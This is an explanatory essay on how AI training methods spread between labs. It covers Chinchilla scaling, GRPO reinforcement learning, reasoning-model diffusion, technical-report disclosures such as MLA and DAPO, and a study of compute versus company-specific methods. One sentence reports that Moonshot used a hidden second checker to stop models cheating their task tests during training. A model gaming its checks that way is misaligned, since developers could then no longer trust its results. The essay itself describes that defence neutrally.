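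L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found problems in how DeepMind had fitted this formula (*Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt*). Their corrected version agrees better with DeepMind's other two estimates, which strengthens the main result.

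To test the rule at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

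Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference in OpenAI's rule to the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training moves the weights. Developers normally lower it as a run goes on. The OpenAI researchers used the same schedule for runs of every length and took results partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, and it skewed the comparison towards larger models. Later researchers have disputed how much of the difference this explains.

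Compute-optimal scaling is an extreme case for secrecy because the result took hundreds of training runs to establish, but one person can tell it to another in a sentence.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic already know?

Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and talks regularly to staff at the big labs. He mentions this in passing and doesn't explain how he knows it or how long people at the two companies had known.

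Some circumstantial evidence supports him about OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an online meetup that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more computing power. Training a model of the same size with ten times the compute requires about ten times as much text. OpenAI's published rule would have put most of the extra compute into size. Altman's plan therefore departed from that rule and moved in the direction DeepMind later recommended.

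Ethan Caballero, then a student at the Mila institute in Montreal, recalled in a 2022 interview with The Inside View (*Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*) that a member of an online forum had pointed out that Altman said the same thing six months before DeepMind's paper. *Is the scaling race finally on?*, posted on the forum LessWrong a week after the paper, also noted that DeepMind's results matched OpenAI's strategy over the previous year.

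This evidence is thin. The forum comment rests on Altman's remarks, and the LessWrong post may well do too, so they add little independent support. The remarks survive only through an attendee's notes, which the attendee removed at Altman's request. A company might also choose a smaller model because each answer costs less to produce. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to the plan. Nothing corroborates what Shlegeris said about Anthropic. His statement is best treated as one well-placed person's report, with slight support for the part about OpenAI.

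If he is right, two or three labs had the same secret and only one of them published it. The others' silence had delayed its spread by some months, until DeepMind's paper ended the secrecy for all of them. This seems to fit the weakest-link argument, although the lab that published was one of the strongest. DeepMind also doesn't seem to have hurried to publish. Caballero had heard that both Gopher and Chinchilla finished training a year before their papers came out. Gopher's documentation supports this for Gopher, but the claim about Chinchilla is hearsay.

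If DeepMind had not published, the correction would quite possibly have taken several more months to appear, and perhaps much longer, but nobody has estimated the delay. The experiments were not especially expensive. The largest of the nine budgets was 3 × 10²¹ operations for each run, about half of one percent of what Gopher used. Dozens of companies and some universities could have afforded at least a smaller version. But nobody had published a correction for more than two years, probably because researchers trusted the existing rule. A respected lab's public mistake kept capable people from looking, much as a secret would have. Altman's hint was available for about six months, and no other lab published a paper on the subject in that time.

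### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The case of reasoning models comes closest to what the weakest-link argument describes. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI started developing the idea in 2021. He gives the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do, but only with time and something to write on. Earlier language models had to answer almost immediately.

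Models could learn only so much about reasoning by imitation, because people publish their conclusions and rarely the thoughts that led to them. OpenAI therefore let the model write out a chain of thought, a long stretch of working before the answer, and used reinforcement learning to train it to use whichever kinds of working led to correct answers.

OpenAI has not published its algorithm. The best-known public one is DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works like this:

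1. The developer gives the model a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes a group of answers, say eight, each with its own chain of thought. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
3. A program scores each answer, for instance 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't grade the working.
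4. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group and computes its "advantage", a number that is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in the better answers more probable and every token in the worse ones less probable. It limits how much a single update can change, and it usually adds a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started.
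6. The updated model moves on to new questions.

The advantage of answer *i*, with score *rᵢ*, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to 2.6, so the model learns most from a rare success. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The developer therefore needs many problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

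Because only the final result counts, the model can reach it by any method. If checking its work or abandoning a bad approach leads to more right answers, the algorithm makes those habits more common, although no one programmed them.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict how well each partly written answer will do, and compares the result with that prediction. The second model is often as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

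In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published GRPO in a paper about a mathematical model called DeepSeekMath. In November 2024, Ai2 released the models and code for Tülu 3, which it had also trained partly on checkable answers. The ingredients of a reasoning model were therefore partly public before most labs had one. But outsiders, like DeepMind and Google before GPT-3, did not know how much they would gain by scaling up, in this case with much more of this training and much longer chains of thought.

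### Ten months, then four

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems and which some staff considered a possible breakthrough. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how it worked. OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its training.

For nearly ten of the fourteen months between the report and R1, rivals had only rumours, and no other lab is known to have had a comparable model. Shlegeris gives this as one of the few big examples of a company keeping a capability to itself. Ten months is a minimum, because the project existed before reporters heard of it. Then OpenAI put such a model on sale, and a little over four months later anyone could read how to make one.

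OpenAI had tried to protect the method after launch by showing users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, partly so that competitors couldn't train on the original. But it also said that the model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts in which accuracy rose with both more training and more time to think, which gave well-equipped rivals a good idea of what to try.

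| Date | Model | Since o1-preview | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks | Access to a chatbot |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks | Weights, but no full recipe |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks | Access to the model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 19 weeks | Weights and a technical report |
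| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI Kimi k1.5 | 19 weeks | A technical report, but no weights |

McGrew said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in just a few months, after OpenAI had worked on it for years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that some followers used several times less computing power. It estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, much more speculatively, ten times that for o1.

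DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all had working reasoning models before the R1 paper appeared, so none of them needed it to get started. OpenAI's launch seems to have mattered far more to the strongest followers than DeepSeek's paper did.

Moonshot AI described a similar approach in its report on Kimi k1.5, which came out on the same day as R1. Moonshot trained its model with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and found that it needed neither tree search, which explores many partial solutions, nor a second model to predict scores. Like GRPO, its algorithm compared each answer with the average for its group. If DeepSeek had not published, the basic method would still have become public at practically the same time.

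If both had kept quiet, Ai2's public code would still have covered part of the method. A complete description might have come four months later, in May 2025, when Alibaba's report on Qwen3 described how the company trained its own reasoning models. But Alibaba's researchers had read the R1 paper by then, and without it they might have taken longer or said less. Several labs could have published at around the same time, so silencing any one of them would have delayed disclosure only a little.

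DeepSeek released R1's weights, and R1 showed its whole chain of thought, so other developers could use it to generate training examples for their own models. DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, according to Epoch AI. A group that couldn't afford much reinforcement learning could now get a fairly good reasoning model without it, which neither Kimi k1.5's report nor o1's summaries would have allowed. R1 also prompted another round of openness, this time in response to a rival's openness. Baidu, the Chinese search company, dropped its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

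The evidence for the weakest-link argument is mixed. After OpenAI released a product, labs that publish their research caught up within weeks and made the method public within months, as the argument's premise predicts. But the premise seems to have been false during the ten months before the release.

OpenAI was apparently the only lab that knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought, but it may not have realised this. Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. This too is second-hand, but a lab deciding whether to stay silent can't easily find out whether its rivals have the same method, because asking them would reveal the secret. A lab can also make the opposite mistake. With compute-optimal scaling, a lab that thought it was alone might have been guarding something that two others also had.

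### Products as clues

Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough at one AI lab may help its rivals match it, as happened with the four-minute mile. Runners had long failed to break four minutes, but after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, others soon followed. Epoch AI's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information.

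How much a product reveals about a method depends on what the method does. Anyone who used o1-preview could see that it spent time thinking before it answered. Similarly, interest in GPT-3 surged when people began posting online what they had done with it, rather than when the paper appeared. But users can't see a method that only makes training cheaper. GPT-4's customers couldn't tell how many tokens it had been trained on per parameter, and if Altman had said nothing about its size, outsiders would have had no clue to discuss. Labs can probably hide such savings longer than they can hide a new ability, at least until someone else discovers them.

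For conspicuous methods, most of the delay comes before the launch, and competition is shortening that period. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after pretraining and the work behind o1 for at least ten months. Shlegeris doubts that it could wait that long now, because companies release models soon after they finish testing them. Anthropic at first decided not to offer its Mythos model to the public, but it still published the model's test results a month after it began using the model internally. Shlegeris estimates that, for making AI go well, knowing everything an employee of a leading lab knows is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers safety practices and unreleased models as well as training methods, so it isn't an estimate of how long a method stays secret, but it suggests that secrets are now fairly short-lived.

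He expects this to reverse if one company pulls far ahead, for instance because its AI systems speed up its own research. Such a company would be under less pressure to sell its best model and could use it privately instead, so its rivals would lose the clue that helped them most in 2024.

Labs also have plenty left to hide after a basic recipe is published. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, McGrew says that by 2025 people outside the leading labs were probably no longer seeing the newer refinements to reasoning. He remembers reading academic papers earlier and recognising ideas that his own lab had found long before. Some improvements take time even when they are obvious. While training o1, OpenAI knew that the model should be able to use tools, such as a search engine, while reasoning, but it took about six more months to build and release o3, which could do this.

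## What technical reports disclose and what they leave out

Labs that publish technical reports still keep some things secret. The second premise of the weakest-link argument is that these reports are detailed enough for other labs to use, which is truer of some parts of a training method than of others.

A technical report is a paper that a developer releases with a model or soon after, usually without peer review. It can disclose very little. OpenAI called its 2023 paper on GPT-4 a technical report, but left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 ran to about 90 pages and covered almost everything except the training texts.

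### Six reports compared

The table compares the Llama 3 report with five later reports from Chinese labs: DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025, with a fuller version in *Nature* that September), Alibaba's Qwen3 (May 2025), and DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (both 2026). Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate.

| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 |
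|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full | Full | Same as V3 | Full | Full | Full |
| Hyperparameters | Most | Most | Few, then most in *Nature* | Few | Most for pretraining | Some |
| Training infrastructure | Detailed | Detailed | Brief at first | Very little | Detailed | Detailed |
| Data mix | Four broad shares | Categories | Problem types, later with counts | Categories | Categories | Collection methods |
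| Reinforcement-learning environments | Not used | Brief | Described, not released | Number of problems | Platform, not tasks | Platform and how tasks were made |
| Failed experiments | A few | A few | Two | Hardly any | A few | A few |
| Training code | Very little | Some parts, later | None | None | Some parts | Some parts |

Labs disclose most about architecture, which anyone with the weights could work out anyway. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, takes Kimi K3's layout from the model's released configuration file. Three days after Moonshot announced K3, another developer previewed a model of similar size but did not disclose its layout.

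Settings are less visible from outside, and DeepSeek has disclosed many of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of layers, the peak learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁴ for the larger model), the largest batch (94.4 million tokens) and the stages in which training sequences grew from 4,000 to a million tokens. Disclosing them probably matters less than it seems to, since Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would have saved a replicator only about 8% of the computing cost.

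DeepSeek's account of what went wrong while training V4 may be more valuable. The model's prediction error sometimes jumped, and restarting from an earlier copy of the weights helped only temporarily. The researchers traced the jumps to extreme values in the model's expert layers, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. One was to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the system switches it on only after a jump. The other was to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works, but another lab with the same problem can copy them.

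Other reports contain similar warnings. For V3, DeepSeek tried to store one kind of intermediate value in a more compact number format, and found that training broke down on a model with about 16 billion parameters. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot found that starting K3's image-reading component from an existing model made training unstable, so it trained the component from scratch. The reports give solutions for most of these failures. Dead ends rarely get into a report, though the R1 paper describes two: grading individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of partial answers.

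Technical reports describe infrastructure at length, but other labs find these details harder to reuse. DeepSeek designed much of V3's training system around the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China with slower connections than its standard version. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese lab Z.ai, describes how the company adapted its model to seven families of Chinese chips. A lab with different hardware can borrow the ideas but has to redo much of the engineering.

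Labs disclose least about data. Meta said that roughly half of Llama 3's training text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English, but it did not name the sources. DeepSeek says only that V4's corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens and includes mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with particular attention to scientific papers. A rival would learn from this what kinds of text to collect, but not how much of each or how DeepSeek filtered the web pages.

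A report can also come out later than the model. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, the news article *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. The report came out eleven days later, but Moonshot had published the two main changes to the architecture separately before the launch.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) is a good example of what a lab can share in a report. It greatly reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. DeepSeek introduced it with its V2 model in May 2024 and used it again in V3 and R1.

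Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it multiplies that token's query by each earlier token's key to score how relevant the earlier token is. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, weighted by those scores. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

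The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers. With ordinary attention, it would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers.

MLA stores a compressed version instead. The model first multiplies the token's internal representation, *h*, by a matrix that shrinks it to a list of 512 numbers, called the latent vector:

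c = W_down h

Each head *i* has two more matrices that can recover its key and value from that one list:

kᵢ = W_key,ᵢ c and vᵢ = W_value,ᵢ c

The model learns all these matrices in training, so it learns to keep whatever information the heads need. Only *c* goes into the cache.

Rebuilding 128 keys and values for every earlier token would be slow, but the model doesn't have to do it. The relevance score is the query multiplied by the key, and the order of the multiplications can change:

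q · (W_key c) = (W_keyᵀ q) · c

The model can transform the new token's query once and compare it directly with the stored latent vectors. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

Models like V3 record a token's position in the text by rotating the numbers in its key by an angle that depends on the position. This rotation comes between the query and W_key and differs for every token, so the rearrangement no longer works. DeepSeek left the compressed part unrotated and added a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, to carry the position. The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

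The next table shows how much this saves for a model of V3's shape, at two bytes per number. The middle row is for grouped-query attention, an earlier method from Google in which several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3 uses this method with eight sets of keys and values.

| Type of attention | Numbers stored per token per layer | Memory per token | Memory for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
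| Ordinary | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, eight sets | 2,048 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

With ordinary attention, one long conversation would fill the memory of more than six H800s, which have 80 gigabytes each, before counting the model's weights. MLA needs 57 times less memory. Most labs were already using grouped-query attention, so a fairer comparison is with that, and there MLA reduces memory by a factor of about 3.6. DeepSeek also reported that its test models performed slightly better with MLA than with ordinary attention, and worse with grouped-query attention. The saving helps with training as well as with serving customers, because a model has to generate enormous numbers of long answers during reinforcement learning.

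An engineer who understands transformers could implement MLA from these equations and the sizes of the matrices, both of which DeepSeek published.

### Who adopted DeepSeek's designs

Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but with fewer attention heads. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's report, says K2 has 64 heads, half as many as V3. Moonshot's tests showed that doubling them to 128 would improve the model's loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but increase the computing needed to run it on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. Because Moonshot published this finding, another lab using MLA can read both DeepSeek's design and Moonshot's change to it.

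A lab can adopt another lab's published method within months. In September 2025, DeepSeek presented sparse attention, in which the model uses only a selection of earlier tokens. Z.ai used it in GLM-5, released the following February.

Kimi K3 still uses MLA, but only in 24 of its 93 layers. The others use Moonshot's own method, which stores a fixed amount of information however long the text gets. Neurohive adds that K3 uses no position rotations, which removes the problem that DeepSeek's extra 64 numbers solved. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, traces two more of K3's features to DeepSeek: its division into shared and specialised experts, and its way of balancing the work among them. V3 balanced the work by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed step. Moonshot found a way to calculate the right adjustment directly.

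DeepSeek also borrows published methods. For V4 it switched to Muon, a training algorithm that the researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted to larger models the next year. It cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for its cap on extreme values. Even a closed lab's occasional open release can therefore help a rival train its next model.

DeepSeek has since replaced MLA. V4 merges the cached entries of neighbouring tokens, combining four into one in some layers and 128 into one in others. For a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. DeepSeek published this design too, so labs that adopted MLA can read about it.

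These cases are strong evidence that other labs can use what DeepSeek publishes about architecture. They don't show that the papers alone were enough, because DeepSeek also released weights, configuration files and code for running its models. Engineers can check these when a paper is unclear. Not every lab has adopted MLA. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, describes models that follow DeepSeek's design for experts and copy the layer sizes of three Qwen3 models, but use grouped-query attention.

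### Trying to follow the R1 paper

A learning algorithm is harder to copy than an architecture, because a copy can run without errors and still produce a mediocre model. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it released neither the training code nor the training problems. Within days, other groups started trying to reproduce the result.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, organised Open-R1, the best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1. It planned to distil R1 into smaller models, then reproduce the reinforcement learning, and finally put the whole sequence together. In late May it announced that it had finished the first step. It had collected 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that did about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. This took four months and depended more on R1's weights than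 on the description of its training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the licence allowed free reproduction and broad reuse, so Hugging Face did not need permission.

A team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tested DeepSeek's description of its training. The team, whose system is called DAPO, used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also used for one of its experiments. The trained model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about five problems.

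They then looked for what was missing, and found several things:

- **Answers that are too long.** Training systems cut answers off at a maximum length and mark them wrong, even if the reasoning was good up to that point. The team first ignored such answers, then introduced a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit.
- **A limit on rare tokens.** GRPO normally stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has all the room it needs. Unusual ideas stay unusual, and the model soon writes almost the same answer every time. The team raised the upper limit to 28%.
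- **Unequal weight for long answers.** GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. The team gave every token the same weight.
- **Questions that teach nothing.** GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group gets the same score, and this happens more and more often as the model improves. The team kept sampling until each batch was full of questions that the model got right only some of the time.

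| Version, each adding to the one before | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the limit | 36% |
| Higher limit for rare tokens | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Only questions with mixed results | 50% |
| DeepSeek's result, for comparison | 47% |

The final version beat DeepSeek's score with half the training steps. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the team added the changes, so the last change isn't necessarily the most important.

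In mid-March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, the team published the four fixes, the training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. Mistral, a French developer, used the higher limit for rare tokens in its Magistral reasoning model that June, and by November Ai2 had used most of the fixes in Olmo 3. What DeepSeek had left out of its paper therefore remained scarce for only about two months, until another lab published it.

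It's unclear how much DeepSeek was hiding. Some of the gap between 30% and 47% may come from differences in the training problems rather than missing tricks. But the version of the R1 paper in *Nature* suggests at least one missing detail mattered. It gives the limit on probability changes for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. That limit was so loose that it would rarely have had any effect, and the paper warns that a tight limit makes the model worse. The DAPO team had discovered the same problem on its own six months earlier.

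ByteDance is also unusually capable of working from the R1 paper, because it has a large research staff and plenty of chips. A university group that got 30% might have concluded that the method didn't work very well. But labs strong enough to matter to the argument had a usable description in the R1 paper in January and a fairly complete one by March.

### Releases that include the data and code

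Some labs publish far more than DeepSeek does. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) names four fully open reports that show how language models work: EleutherAI's Pythia and three generations of Ai2's Olmo. With Olmo 3, Ai2 released the training texts, the code for each stage, and copies of the model saved at many points during training. A researcher can see which documents the model had been trained on when it learned to do something, and can restart training from any saved copy with different data.

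These models used to be well behind the best open-weight ones, so a lab near the frontier could learn only so much from them. K2-Horizon, which has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2, narrows the gap. It is a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. IFM released:

- 21.6 terabytes of training data
- 380 saved copies of the models
- logs from 58 training runs
- 17 code repositories

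The release also includes the programs that collected, filtered and generated the data. IFM says open releases disclose this part of development least often. The programs used other models to write about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. IFM didn't release the data for the later stages of training in the same form, but anyone can regenerate it with the published programs, though this takes some computing power.

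IFM reports that its largest model came first or second on most coding and agent tests in a comparison with four open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but did worse on expert-level science. IFM ran the comparison itself and didn't include Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4, so K2-Horizon is probably still some way behind the best models.

The report is unusually frank about problems in reinforcement learning that a company selling a product might prefer not to mention. When the researchers trained their smallest model on mathematics late in the process, its answers lost their variety, so the researchers alternated between mathematics and programming instead. Long agent tasks made the small models prone to getting stuck in loops, and the researchers added a short stage of training to stop it.

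Releases like this are still rare. Mozilla examined sixteen releases in August 2026, a few months before K2-Horizon appeared, and none of them included a data recipe.

But one complete release can make up for a lot of incomplete ones, because a report that leaves something out is still useful if another lab has published the missing part. A reader can take an architecture from DeepSeek, a training algorithm from Moonshot, fixes to GRPO from ByteDance and a data recipe from IFM. The result may not be as good as what any of these companies has privately, since IFM's recipe might be worse than DeepSeek's unpublished one, but it is better than you would expect from any single report.

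### Which methods spread and which stay private

Architectures and learning algorithms spread easily because they fit into a few equations and a competent team can check that it has implemented them correctly. Other labs have repeatedly copied them within months. Fixes for unstable training also spread when a lab chooses to describe them. Most of what reports leave out is data: the exact mixture of texts, the rules for filtering them, and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Some know-how never gets written down, such as an experienced engineer's sense of which warning signs in a training run can be ignored.

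Readers can't easily tell how much the undisclosed methods contribute. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the methods behind Kimi K2 need about 2.5 times as much computing as Moonshot's new ones to reach the same result. That figure combines the gains from the new architecture, which Moonshot explained, with the gains from better training and data recipes, which it explained only in part. A lab that copies the architecture will get some of the improvement but can't know in advance how much.

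The private part also seems to be growing. Reinforcement learning used to need little more than a list of questions with known answers, which a rival could make for itself. Alibaba said it used 3,995 such questions for the main reasoning stage of Qwen3, and the DAPO team put together 17,000 as part of an eight-week project.

Training an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, takes much more preparation. The developer has to build environments, simulated workplaces where the model can act and a program can check what it achieved. DeepSeek describes the platform that runs hundreds of thousands of these at once for V4, but doesn't list the tasks. Neurohive reports that Moonshot started 51 million separate sandboxes from about 1.5 million different starting setups while training and testing K3.

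Moonshot has been fairly open about how it did this. It first tried containers, the usual way of isolating programs on a shared computer, but the agents' behaviour crashed them, so it built a sandbox system out of small virtual machines. To produce tasks, it had agents build a map of topics by searching the web and then write problems from real documents on each topic. To stop models from cheating, it used two checking programs, one that gives the model feedback and another that the model never sees, which tests it on different cases. According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the release, six engineering repositories are under permissive licences, including the sandbox system.

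The training datasets remain private. A lab that reads the report knows how to build a system for producing environments and can download some of its components, but it still has to run the system, check the output and pay for the computing. In early 2025, a strong team could replace what DeepSeek had withheld in about two months. Nobody has yet reported doing the same for K3's environments, which would probably take longer.

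## How much of a follower's delay comes from missing methods

A lab that copies DeepSeek's attention mechanism or ByteDance's fixes to GRPO still needs chips to train a model. The third premise of the weakest-link argument is that missing methods, rather than a shortage of chips, hold followers back. Researchers have tested a similar claim by comparing models' scores with the computing power that went into them.

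### Compute and methods in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and estimated its training compute from its numbers of parameters and training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

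log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + residual

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The 0.79 means that ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. The period term is the same for every model released in the same few months, so it captures improvements that all developers share. The company term is the same for all of one developer's models, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is the part of a particular model's score that the other terms don't explain.

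Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute. The period effect between the first year of data and the last nine months is 0.69, so shared progress let a developer in late 2024 match a given score with about 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023 (10^(0.69/0.79)). Company effects vary more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

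At the frontier, compute contributes far more than shared progress or differences between companies. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference between the companies adds 0.3. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which they summarize as 80% to 90%.

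Below the frontier, methods matter much more. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 50 times less compute, and the reduction is about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. On these figures, having the best model depends on compute, but how much compute others need to reach a level that someone has already passed depends largely on methods.

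### Problems with the frontier result

The 88% depends on a guess about GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so the researchers used an outsider's estimate, which implies training compute of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4. GPT-4.5 also looks oddly inefficient in the regression, with an unexplained shortfall of 1.3 in log-odds relative to Llama 2, as it would if the compute estimate were too high. If the true figure is ten times lower, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and most of the shortfall disappears.

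Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose sizes came from that source. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, and compute still makes the largest contribution. But they count about 6 × 10²⁵ operations for V3, while Epoch AI counts 3.3 × 10²⁴. The larger number matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token.

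On Epoch AI's figures, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B but scored 73% instead of 30%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, four times the compute adds about 0.5, out of a total rise of 1.8. Most of the improvement must have come from something else. This is only a rough check, because correcting every model of this type would also change the 0.79, but it suggests that the study overstates the contribution of compute and understates DeepSeek's.

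The company term also doesn't isolate secret methods, because it includes a developer's data and any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the developer trained on. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The study counts only the retraining, but the original took more compute than Flan-UL2 did. Nvidia's 50-fold saving in compute was therefore available only to someone who already had a good model.

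There is hardly any data for the labs whose secrecy matters most. The study estimates that OpenAI has a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the margin of error runs from no advantage to several hundredfold. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The study also rests mainly on one benchmark, although a check on competition mathematics gave broadly similar results. It leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. When the researchers included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

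A lab can use 5,000 times as much compute only if it knows how to split a run across tens of thousands of chips and keep it stable for months. That knowledge is a method in the sense used here, but its benefits appear in the regression as gains from compute.

### Epoch AI's argument about a tenfold gap

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 with a different argument. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by being more efficient, and considers three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the poorer lab much more than the richer one, because if both became twice as efficient, the gap would still be tenfold.

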